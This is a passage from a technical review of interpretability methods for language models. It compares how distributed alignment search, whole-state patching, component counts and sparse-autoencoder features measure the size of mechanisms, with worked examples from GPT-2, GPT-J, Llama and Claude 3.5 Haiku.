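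The exceptions also suggest that the effect comes from the training objective. In 28 cases, some direction could exceed T but the one found by cross-entropy DAS did not, and 27 of these came from tasks where the base's answer was always "ever". The models gave "ever" a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further would have increased z but hardly changed the cross-entropy loss.

Reporting IIA instead of the size of the effect doesn't avoid the problem. In 555 of the 1,103 cases, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching, whose IIA at this site is the network's accuracy on the source prompts. In another 317 cases, both scores were perfect, so IIA didn't show the excess even though it was still there.

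### Results inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz then searched for directions at sites throughout six small models, where a site is one part of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that a change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch to another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 T). But a map of the mechanism that included every place where DAS has an effect would contain thousands of places through which the network passes on almost nothing about the variable.

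Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. The weight a later head gives each token position depends partly on the state there, so a learned direction can make the head attend to a position that would otherwise get little weight. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the total excess of DAS fell by 58%, but the total effect of whole-state patching fell by only about 10%.

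The choice of target matters more at single sites than at the final state. When the squared error used the total effect T as its target, the learned effect still ended a median of 0.09 T above the effect of whole-state patching, because most single sites do not produce the total effect. When the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effect ended close to it.

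### Larger subspaces

To first order, the effect of swapping k perpendicular directions is the sum of their separate effects. Swapping a subspace, like swapping a single direction, can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because the subspace can leave out directions with negative effects.

At the final state, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained subspaces with 2, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions. Nearly every case that exceeded T with one dimension also did so with more, wherever the larger size made an excess possible. In tasks with two possible answers, the median effect of these larger subspaces was between 0.97 and 1.01 times that of a single direction. The theory predicts this plateau. If the output always responds to the same direction, the largest possible effect is the same for every k below d and falls to T only when k = d. Even subspaces that left out just one dimension exceeded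 T in 1,129 of 1,149 cases.

In an indirect object task with twenty names, however, a single direction had a median effect of only 0.15–0.23 T, because different pairs contrast different names and one direction can't cover all of them. With 16 dimensions, the DAS effect exceeded T in every case, ranging from 1.13 to 1.60 T, so testing only k = 1 would have missed the excess.

### Consequences for a measured dimension

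Tanyel and Ayvaz study the size of effects, not the size of mechanisms, so the consequences for dimension are an inference from their results.

A statement such as "three dimensions carry 95% of the effect" compares the effect of those dimensions with the effect of the whole state. The percentage isn't a share of a whole, because some directions can have negative effects. In the example with two dimensions, one direction has 121% of the whole state's effect and the other has −21%. Similarly, a subspace with 95% could leave out directions with effects of +30% and −25%.

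A sweep over k can also level off too early. Suppose that a task has two kinds of prompt pair:

- In the first, the state changes by (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0, 2).
- In the second, the state changes by (0, 1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1, 2).

Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on both kinds of pair. The learned direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 also has an effect of √3 × 1/√3 = 1 on both, so a sweep that stops once it matches the whole state's effect would give a dimension of 1. But the inputs change the state along two directions, and any single direction in the plane of those two has an average effect of 0.5. The learned direction reaches 1 by also using the third coordinate, which is dormant.

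A target-aimed objective would not prevent this mistake, because the direction reaches the target exactly on every pair. Restricting the search to directions along which normal inputs vary is more promising. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if a subspace contains all the differences between base and source states, searching only inside it narrows the range of possible effects around the effect of patching the whole state. In an example they calculate, with a state of 2,048 numbers and an angle of 80 degrees, an unrestricted direction can reach 3.38 times the whole state's effect, compared with a maximum of about 1.03 times inside a subspace spanned by the direction of change and seven random directions. If an ordinary sweep gives a smaller dimension than a restricted one, the difference may come from directions that the network does not normally use.

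### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction or subspace:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when another part of the sentence is patched at the same layer, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
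3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The whole check requires at most five runs of the model per test pair and no further training.

The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B and the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the source prompt, "vile" replaces "sweet" and "hated" replaces "cherished". All effects are averages over the task's test pairs, in multiples of T.

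| Site | DAS | Whole-state patching | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at either layer. Whole-state patching reverses the order, and the DAS effect at "cherished" almost disappears when attention is frozen. Freezing attention changes nothing at the final state because no attention follows it, so the excess there comes entirely from the geometry.

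A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a direction carries the variable. In the three-unit copying network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state and would pass this check. The reference can also be too low, because it combines at most two parts of a sentence and so misses effects that need three or more.

### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

Whole-state patching tests a direction at one site. Researchers also use broader controls that measure how much the search can achieve when there is nothing to find.

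Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance (50%) on the equality task. In small networks, training the rotation did not raise the IIA above chance, but the IIA rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot create new behavior from random structure, but that a large enough random network contains structure DAS can use. This supports the measurements in their own 16-neuron network. It gives less support to measurements in language models, whose states have thousands of dimensions, and Arora and colleagues found that DAS has some effect in newly initialized Pythia models. Running the same sweep on an untrained copy of a model would show how much of each score the search can produce by itself.

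A control task keeps the trained network but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones. Arora and colleagues include such tasks in CausalGym because DAS is powerful enough to make a model produce arbitrary outputs. They report selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on the control task. In Pythia-1b, DAS has an average effect of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for the direction of a linear probe. But the probe has higher selectivity, at 4.24 compared with 3.34 for DAS. The probe also has higher selectivity in every larger model they tested and in the next two smaller ones.

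These comparisons contain an error, but it probably doesn't explain the DAS excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code mixes up the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed the error and reran those tasks on five smaller models, probes and differences between averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching. DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times that level, as expected if the excess comes from DAS's objective.

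A control task gives one correction for a whole task, so it can't identify the sites where the effect comes from DAS rather than from the network. Using an untrained network as a control has a similar limit, and neither control replaces a measurement at each site.

### Maps that are not rotations

All the dimensions so far are counts of coordinates after a rotation. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, also allows an experimenter to apply any invertible function to the state, swap some of the resulting coordinates and apply the inverse. Networks may store some variables in a curved form that a rotation can't isolate but a more general function might.

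Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the function, the test becomes empty. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, a function exists that matches them perfectly. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
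- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works like an enormous lookup table. Every input produces a different state, so the state determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. The function writes the value of the chosen variable into one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The inverse function can send this combination to any state that leads to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

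The proof gives each variable exactly one coordinate. If any invertible function is allowed, every variable of every suitable algorithm has a dimension of 1 under these assumptions, so the dimension gives no information about the network. A single coordinate can hold more than one number. For example, alternating the digits of 0.37 and 0.52 combines them into the coordinate 0.3572, and swapping that coordinate replaces both numbers.

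A proof that a function exists doesn't mean that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks. On the equality task, rotations could no longer locate the two comparisons by the third layer, as in the original experiment, but the non-linear maps had a nearly perfect IIA at every layer. These maps also reached an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights. The conclusion that a variable has a small dimension at one layer and no measurable dimension at a later one therefore depends on using rotations.

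The results on language models were even more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used an indirect object task and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the two names. Their non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in Pythia models with random weights. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

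The non-linear map's IIA on the test prompts was low when they used a different set of names from the training prompts. The map had learned something specific to the training names, which an ordinary test with familiar names did not reveal. Testing on a separate set of names, entities or values is therefore especially important when the map is flexible.

Restricting the map to rotations prevents this kind of packing, because a rotation can't combine two independent coordinates into one without losing information. But the restriction also builds in an assumption about how the network stores variables. A position on a circle takes up two dimensions after a rotation, while a non-linear map can describe it with one, the angle. Both numbers are correct, but they can't be compared, so experimenters need to report the class of maps they searched along with the dimension.

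Rotations aren't a complete safeguard either. Sutter and colleagues note that even their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz later measured. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to prefer rotations because rotations' scores follow what the network has learned, but they say they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly. Otherwise, they recommend weighing the IIA against the complexity of the map, though they know of no principled way to do this.

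## Counting components for the same behavior

Comparing a component count with a subspace dimension for the same behavior requires knowing what the researchers counted and where.

### Indirect objects

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues explain indirect object identification with a circuit containing 26 of these heads, where a circuit is a connected set of components that accounts for a behavior. In the residual stream after layer 8, the signal for name position takes up only one direction, the one that passed the tests for an unused pathway.

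The 26 heads cover the whole path from prompt to answer, while the direction describes the signal at one point on that path. If ten more heads helped detect the repetition, the component count would be 36, but the signal could still have one dimension. If the task had three possible name positions, the signal might need two dimensions even with the same heads involved.

A more direct comparison is between the direction and the four heads that Wang and colleagues found writing to it, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8. Each head works with 64 numbers, so swapping all four replaces 256 numbers to change a signal that needs only one number. Mueller and colleagues tested smaller sets of these heads against a causal model that predicts the difference between the two names' scores. For name position, the best set had three heads and a mean squared error of 2.45, compared with 5.81 for the best single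 head. For the identity of the repeated name, a single head did best, with an error of about 2.8.

They also trained 32-dimensional DAS subspaces within the heads' outputs, which lowered the errors to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity. These errors are still large. According to the causal model, swapping the name's identity should change the score difference by about 1.5, but an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.4. The position result is more convincing because swapping position should change the difference by 4.0.

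Wang and colleagues therefore count four heads at this cross-section and Mueller and colleagues count three, while Wu and colleagues concluded that all twelve heads in layer 8 help carry the signal. The three groups used different tests, and a head that contributes a little can pass one test and fail another.

The count for the whole path isn't fixed either. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers look only for components that help the model do the task, while others, including Wang and colleagues, also count components that work against it. It also matters whether researchers select whole components or individual connections. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections between components, and average its distance from 1. On this task in GPT-2 Small, the best method for choosing individual connections had an average distance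 of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the best method for choosing whole components and 0.75 for random choices. Part of the gap arises because including a component adds all its outgoing connections to the circuit's size. But the gap also suggests that the task uses only some of each component's connections, which a count of 26 heads can't show.

### Addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) provides both subspace dimensions and component counts for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The paper uses sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J gets 80.5% of them right.

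To describe how the model represents a number a, they fitted the residual stream at the number's token with a formula. Its nine terms are a itself and, for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The terms with period 10 have the same values for 3, 13 and 23, so they depend only on the last digit. With a single period, the formula would describe a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full version a generalized helix. One of the nine terms, the sine with period 2, is sin(πa), which is zero for every whole number a. The generalized helix therefore spans at most eight of the state's 4,096 dimensions, whereas 100 unrelated values could need up to 99.

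To test the formula, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number's token with the formula's value for the right number. The table shows how much each replacement raised the score of the right answer at the layer where it worked best. Principal components are the directions along which the states vary most.

| Replacement for the state | Increase in the right answer's score |
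|---|---|
| Actual state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Helix without the linear term | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Patching the helix has 86% of the effect of patching the whole state. Training can't have inflated this figure, because the helix was fitted only to the states, not to the model's answers. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

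However, the eight dimensions are specific to the task. When the model had to multiply the number by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for nine principal components and 7.86 for the actual state. The model seems to use other parts of the number's representation for multiplication. When it had to say whether a number was odd or even, the helix raised the score slightly more than the actual state did, by 1.11 compared with 0.98. So an excess can occur without any training on the output, though with 100 pairs of prompts this one may be noise.

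Kantamneni and Tegmark counted components at a different site, the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching 17 of the 448 attention heads gave 80% of the effect of patching them all, and they rounded the number up to 20. For the MLP layers they required 95% of the effect, which took 11 of the 28 layers. When they kept only 1% of the neurons, or 4,587, and held the others at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The three counts use different standards, and the head count would probably be higher if it also required 95% of the effect.

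The eight dimensions represent one of the two input numbers, whereas the 4,587 neurons combine both numbers and turn the result into an answer, so the two counts don't measure the same part of the computation. The inputs to these neurons are approximately sums of waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance, so thousands of neurons seem to take their input from the same few dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two helices into one for the sum, so the dimensions describe what enters and leaves this step but not its size.

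Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, counted components in another model, Llama3-8B. For addition, they needed six attention heads and the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers. That makes 3,200 neurons, about 1.5% of those layers' neurons. This total excludes the neurons in earlier layers, most of which they did not try to narrow down.

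The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified respond to simple patterns. One, for example, activates on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to patterns like this. Each neuron helps with only some problems, so the total grows with the variety of problems in the test. In Pythia-6.9B, removing just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. Based on the overlap they report, any two of the four operations share about 70% of their neurons, so adding the four counts would greatly overstate how many neurons the model uses for arithmetic.

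The 3,200 neurons and the eight dimensions come from different models, ranges of numbers and prompts, so their ratio means little. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found helices in Llama3.1-8B, but the helix for the sum had less effect there than in GPT-J.

Unlike counting components, measuring a dimension requires the right causal model, so a behavior can also have a component count but no dimension for the variable an experimenter has in mind. Mueller and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B for the carried one, using 16 dimensions. The best layer had an average IIA of 65%, compared with 45% for whole-state patching. They attribute this apparent success to prompt pairs in which the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. When they chose the source prompt at random, the search failed completely.

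### Different units at the same site

Benchmarks avoid some of these mismatches by comparing several kinds of unit at one site. Huang et al. and Mueller et al. both compare DAS directions with the state's coordinates, principal components and dictionary features. Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions and approximates each state as a combination of a few of them.

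The RAVEL columns in the table show the average of the Cause and Iso scores for Llama2-7B, in percent. The last two columns show the IIA, averaged over layers, for a variable in multiple-choice questions, the position of the right option in the list.

| Unit | RAVEL, new entities | RAVEL, new wordings | Option position, Gemma-2 2B | Option position, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 56.5 | 57.3 | 77 | 77 |
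| State coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | 63 | 66 |
| Dictionary features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 51 | 58 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 52 | 53 |
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44 | 46 |

DAS directions score highest in every column, just as rotated directions beat whole neurons in the equality network. But the RAVEL scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that does nothing would average about 48%. It leaves every attribute unchanged, so its Iso score equals the model's accuracy, about 95%, and its Cause score is close to zero. Dictionary features do no better than this baseline on average. When the target was the language spoken in a city not used in training, they left other attributes unchanged in 91.8% of swaps but changed the language in only 5.0%.

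In the RAVEL comparison, the selection method also varied with the type of unit. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to choose principal components and dictionary features, but chose coordinates and DAS directions by their effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a mask on the output to select units for all three alternatives to DAS. Dictionary features still did no better than plain coordinates.

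Neither benchmark shows how few units are enough. Huang and colleagues tried DAS with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, and the larger sizes usually scored higher. With the extra loss term for side effects, DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the size at 16 dimensions for option position and trained their masks without a penalty on size, so training did not discourage the masks from including harmless coordinates.

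The coordinates aren't components either, since they are entries of the residual stream, whose basis is arbitrary. A score for them shows only how well a variable aligns with that basis.

### Why a small subspace can need many features

Researchers often measure a mechanism's size by counting dictionary features instead of heads or neurons. This count can be much larger than the subspace dimension, even when both describe the same states. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains why.

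Suppose the states for some concept form a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and the dictionary can use only one direction at a time. Each direction then covers one line through the center. With N evenly spaced lines, the point farthest from any line is 90/N degrees from the nearest one, so its error is sin(90°/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 16 directions, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 158. If the dictionary could use two directions at once, it would need only two directions to reproduce every point exactly.

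Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a concept fills part of a subspace with d dimensions, and the dictionary can use only k directions at once, with k smaller than d, the number of directions it needs is at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where t is the length of the states, ε is the allowed error and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. For a concept with three dimensions and one direction at a time, making the error ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 100.

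A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may split a concept into more directions than the concept's subspace has dimensions, even if it can use enough directions at once to span that subspace. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty equal to the sum of their activations. Representing a unit vector halfway between two perpendicular directions takes an activation of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41, while a third direction aligned with the vector takes an activation of 1. Adding the third direction therefore lowers the penalty, although the first two already span the plane. This argument doesn't cover autoencoders that cap the number of active directions instead of penalizing the sum of activations.

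Dalili and Mahdavi used artificial data with known dimensions to test autoencoders with such a cap. The number of directions used for a 16-dimensional concept depended on the cap. With 64 active directions allowed, about 32 directions accounted for 90% of the contribution to the concept, as expected if activations can't be negative and each dimension needs two opposite directions. With 32 allowed, the number rose to 647. Concepts with four dimensions used about eight directions in both cases.

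Months show the same pattern in a real model. In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the average states for the twelve months lie around a ring, and a flat ring spans two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 dictionary features that respond to month names, and the 12 strongest contributed only 28% of the total activation. They then trained an autoencoder whose units are small groups of directions that switch on together, and one group contained the complete ring.

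Removing that group's subspace from the state lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts that call for one, while random controls had no effect. Because the experiment deleted the subspace instead of swapping it, the result doesn't show that the subspace encodes which month it is.

In GPT-2 Small, a classifier using one six-dimensional group identified which member of a category a text mentioned, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with at most 68.9% using up to six ordinary features. But the grouped autoencoder reconstructed the model's states slightly less well, and short descriptions predicted the activity of its groups less accurately than that of single features.

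### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) counted features, dimensions and heads for a single variable, the number of characters already in the current line. The paper studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking that number. The table gives several measures of how the model represents it.

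| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible values in the data | 150 |
| Attention heads in the first two layers that compute it | 11 |
| Dictionary features | 10 |
| Dimensions of the subspace | 6 |
| Dimensions of the curve inside the subspace | 1 |

Each feature covers a range of values, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. Together they trace a curve that twists through the six dimensions. One number is enough to specify a position on the curve, but the curve doesn't lie along a single straight line. A linear probe can be misleading here because it predicts the character count along one direction with an R² of 0.985.

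The extra dimensions appear to be useful. One attention head rotates the curve for the character count to line up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line's width, so the head attends most strongly when the line is almost full. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only stretch or shift them, and multiplying them would not produce a peak near the end of the line.

The curve also helps explain the number of heads. In the first layer, each of the five main heads writes almost along a single direction, and their sum is curved. Five outputs of this kind can span at most five dimensions, so a representation with more dimensions needs more heads or heads whose outputs are already curved. Heads in the next layer produce curved outputs, and using all 11 heads raises the R² for the character count from 0.93 to 0.97.

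Gurnee and colleagues tested the subspace by changing the character count within it on a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, which changed whether the model started a new line. They also deleted the subspace on a larger dataset, which had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. However, they chose six dimensions because these captured 95% of the variance in the average states. Interventions on smaller subspaces might show that fewer dimensions are enough.

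The 11 heads compute only the character count. To decide whether the next word fits, the model also needs the length of that word and the number of characters remaining. The number of characters remaining lies mostly in a two-dimensional subspace that three other heads help to build. The whole behavior therefore uses more than 11 components.

### Dividing a state without a causal model

DAS needs a named variable, and a dictionary may split one variable into many features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* tries to find whole subspaces directly from the activations. It rotates the activation vectors, divides the coordinates into small groups, and adjusts the rotation so that each vector has a close neighbor within every group. If two groups still share too much information, the method merges them. The subspace dimensions therefore depend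 on both the data and the merging threshold.

In an artificial test with 12 dimensions, the method correctly separated two sets of features and gave each a subspace of six dimensions, although each set occupied only five. The subspaces have to add up to the full state, so they also include the unused dimensions. The size of a subspace is therefore best read as an upper bound on the number of dimensions its features occupy.

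In GPT-2 Small, the study swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed, from 0 when all effects are equal to nearly 1 when one subspace has almost all of the effect. The method averaged 0.71 over five tests based on known circuits, compared with 0.56 for clusters of dictionary features and 0.21 for random rotations. For name position in layer 8, though, the clusters scored higher on the unadjusted measure, 0.73 to 0.63. The method looks useful for finding candidate subspaces, which experimenters can then test with interventions.

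### The numbers side by side

The component counts for indirect objects and addition cover much more of the path to the answer than the dimensions do, so the ratio between them would not be meaningful.

| Behavior and model | Component count | Dimension | Site of the dimension | Checks on the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 26 heads | 1, for name position | Residual stream after layer 8, last token | Passes the tests for an unused pathway, but its effect exceeds whole-state patching |
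| Addition, GPT-J | 20 heads and 11 MLP layers, or 4,587 neurons | At most 8, for one input number | Residual stream at the number's token | Has 86% of the effect of whole-state patching and beats nine principal components |
| Addition, Llama3-8B | 6 heads and 3,200 neurons, plus earlier MLP layers | None established for the carry | Residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B | Fails when the source is random |
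| Character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 heads, for this variable only | 6 | Residual stream in early layers | Swaps work on one prompt, but variance determined the size |

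## Deciding whether a few dimensions make a mechanism compact

Suppose a one-dimensional subspace has a high IIA on new pairs, outperforms random directions, and passes the checks for unused pathways and for excess. Then something in the network is small, but it could be either the whole mechanism or only the signal that one part of the mechanism passes to another. If it is the whole mechanism, the hundreds of neurons involved are an implementation detail. The signal interpretation is easier to defend, but there is a serious argument that the whole mechanism is small.

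### The argument for compactness

If swapping k coordinates changes the output as the causal model predicts, then the causal model and the k directions are enough to predict the results of untried swaps. A list of neurons adds nothing to these predictions, just as programmers can describe a sorting program without counting the transistors that run it. Geiger and colleagues reason this way about the equality network, where their best alignment has an IIA of 100%, and call the remaining distinction between the network and the symbolic algorithm "one of implementation".

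Geiger and colleagues trace the use of rotated axes to Paul Smolensky, whose chapter on interpreting neural networks appeared in the collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Smolensky described distributed representations as patterns, meaning linear combinations of the axes of individual units, and proposed that a different set of axes could reveal interpretable structure. Two years later, his *On the proper treatment of connectionism* placed a network's numerical variables below the level of concepts and symbolic descriptions at a higher level. This view supports looking for concepts in directions instead of neurons, but it doesn't imply that the lower level is small.

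The argument is strongest in the residual stream, where almost nothing acts on one coordinate at a time. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model. They modified its normalization step, the only operation that depended on the choice of axes, then rotated the stream at random and adjusted every matrix to match. The model's loss barely changed. Such a rotation would usually change the number of coordinates a mechanism uses, but not the dimension of its subspace.

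Training does make some coordinates behave differently from others. In a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation, since a small model trained with a simpler algorithm had no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream. Since the preferred coordinates seem to be a side effect of training, there is little reason to measure a mechanism by counting them.

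None of this makes the equality network compact, because the subspaces that gave perfect IIA together fill the whole layer. The dimension also depends on more than the algorithm. Of the sizes Geiger and colleagues tested, the smallest to reach an IIA of 0.97 was two dimensions per variable in the 16-neuron network and four in a network with 32 neurons per layer. The causal model was the same for both networks, but the larger one also received longer object vectors.

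A short causal model can also represent a lot of computation. "w equals x" is a single step there, but the network has to compare two lists of numbers to carry it out. A causal model could even have "n is prime" as a single step. A causal model's length depends on which operations its author treats as basic, and IIA doesn't test that choice.

### Every choice between two answers ends in one dimension

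A language model's last operation multiplies its final state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. Let **h** be the final state, and let **u**_A and **u**_B be the rows for two possible answers. Many models first divide the state by a positive number r that measures its overall size. (They also multiply each entry by a fixed weight, which the rows can absorb.) The difference between the two scores is then

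(**u**_A − **u**_B)·**h** / r.

Dividing by r can't change the sign of this difference, so which of the two answers the model ranks higher depends only on the position of **h** along one direction, **u**_A − **u**_B. Swapping that position between inputs makes the model rank the two answers as it did on the source input. This swap uses one dimension (k = 1), needs no training, and gives the same choice between the two answers as whole-state patching.

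This holds whatever the rest of the network does. The dimension at the final state is 1 for a network that decides whether a number is even, for one that decides whether it is prime, and for one with random weights. With m possible answers, m − 1 directions are always enough, because m − 1 differences between scores determine how all the scores compare. A small dimension at this site therefore reflects the number of possible answers, not how hard it is to choose between them.

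Tanyel and Ayvaz report the same geometry in trained models, where the direction along which the score difference changes fastest is nearly identical for every pair when all pairs contrast the same two answers. This direction can vary slightly because r also depends on the state.

The guarantee is weaker at earlier layers. Later layers are nonlinear, so the direction they respond to can vary between inputs. Finding one direction that works for all inputs therefore reveals something about the network. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the direction that separates the two names' scores at the output depends on the names in the prompt. A single direction for name position after layer 8 still works across names, which the output matrix alone could not guarantee.

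A low dimension is predictable from the number of answers if the variable is just the answer under another name and the site comes after the network has computed that answer. Both conditions are therefore worth checking before treating a low dimension as a finding.

### A narrow signal with a wide computation behind it

Even when the dimension is a real finding, it leaves out the parts of the network that write the variable and the parts that read it. A small example shows how much this can omit. Suppose that a network receives 20 true-or-false inputs and has to say whether an odd number of them are true. Let s be the number of true inputs, and let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A hidden layer of 20 neurons can compute the answer as

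ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 19).

This gives 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. The output depends on the hidden layer only along one direction, whose entries are proportional to 1, −2, 2 and so on. Swapping the hidden layer's value along that direction between inputs always gives the source's answer, so the IIA is 100% with k = 1. The swap has the same effect as whole-state patching, so there is no excess, and the direction has no part that leaves the output unchanged.

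All 20 neurons are necessary, though, since holding any one of them at a fixed value makes the network wrong for at least one value of s. A network that only copies its first input needs just one neuron, and its answer also has a dimension of 1, so the dimension does not distinguish that computation from the one that needs 20.

The input to this layer is also one-dimensional, since every neuron depends on the same number, s. An experimenter who measured the signals before and after the layer would find one number entering and one leaving. The computation happens between those measurements, where each neuron bends the line at a different point.

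### When neurons are a meaningful basis

The comparison with transistors does not hold in a layer like this one, where ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons real units of computation, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream.

Arora and colleagues measured how much a circuit's size depends on which units are counted. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for subject-verb agreement circuits made of neurons inside the MLP layers, and separately for circuits made of coordinates of the vectors these layers write to the residual stream. A single matrix turns the neurons' activations into the output vector, so both kinds of circuit describe the same layers doing the same task. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately but not on the output coordinates.

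Arora and colleagues tested their circuits with interventions, so their result is more direct evidence for the special role of neurons than the extreme coordinates in the stream. Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for neuron-aligned representations as indirect, and give such extreme values as an example. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so a circuit of 200 units could contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

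Neurons are real units, but their number isn't necessarily the right measure of a mechanism's size. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. A shorter description might treat 400 neurons as one unit if they all carry out parts of one simple operation. The neuron count can also be too low, because a neuron that contributes to five unrelated operations is still counted only once.

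An attention head is likewise a real unit in one respect, because it computes its own attention pattern. But the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream, and one operation can involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the attention parameters of a small language model into simple pieces without reference to heads, and found that the pieces typically span more than one head.

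### What it costs to describe a subspace

Description length can be used to compare subspaces and components in the same unit. It is the number of bits someone who already has the network's weights would need to pick out a given part of the network.

To specify k directions in a space of d dimensions takes dk numbers. Requiring each direction to have length 1 and all of them to be perpendicular removes k(k + 1)/2 free choices. Rotating the directions among themselves doesn't change the subspace, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. This leaves

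dk − k(k + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

free numbers. For heads or neurons, the cost is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose that many from the total. The table assumes 8 bits for each free number.

| What the description picks out | Free numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
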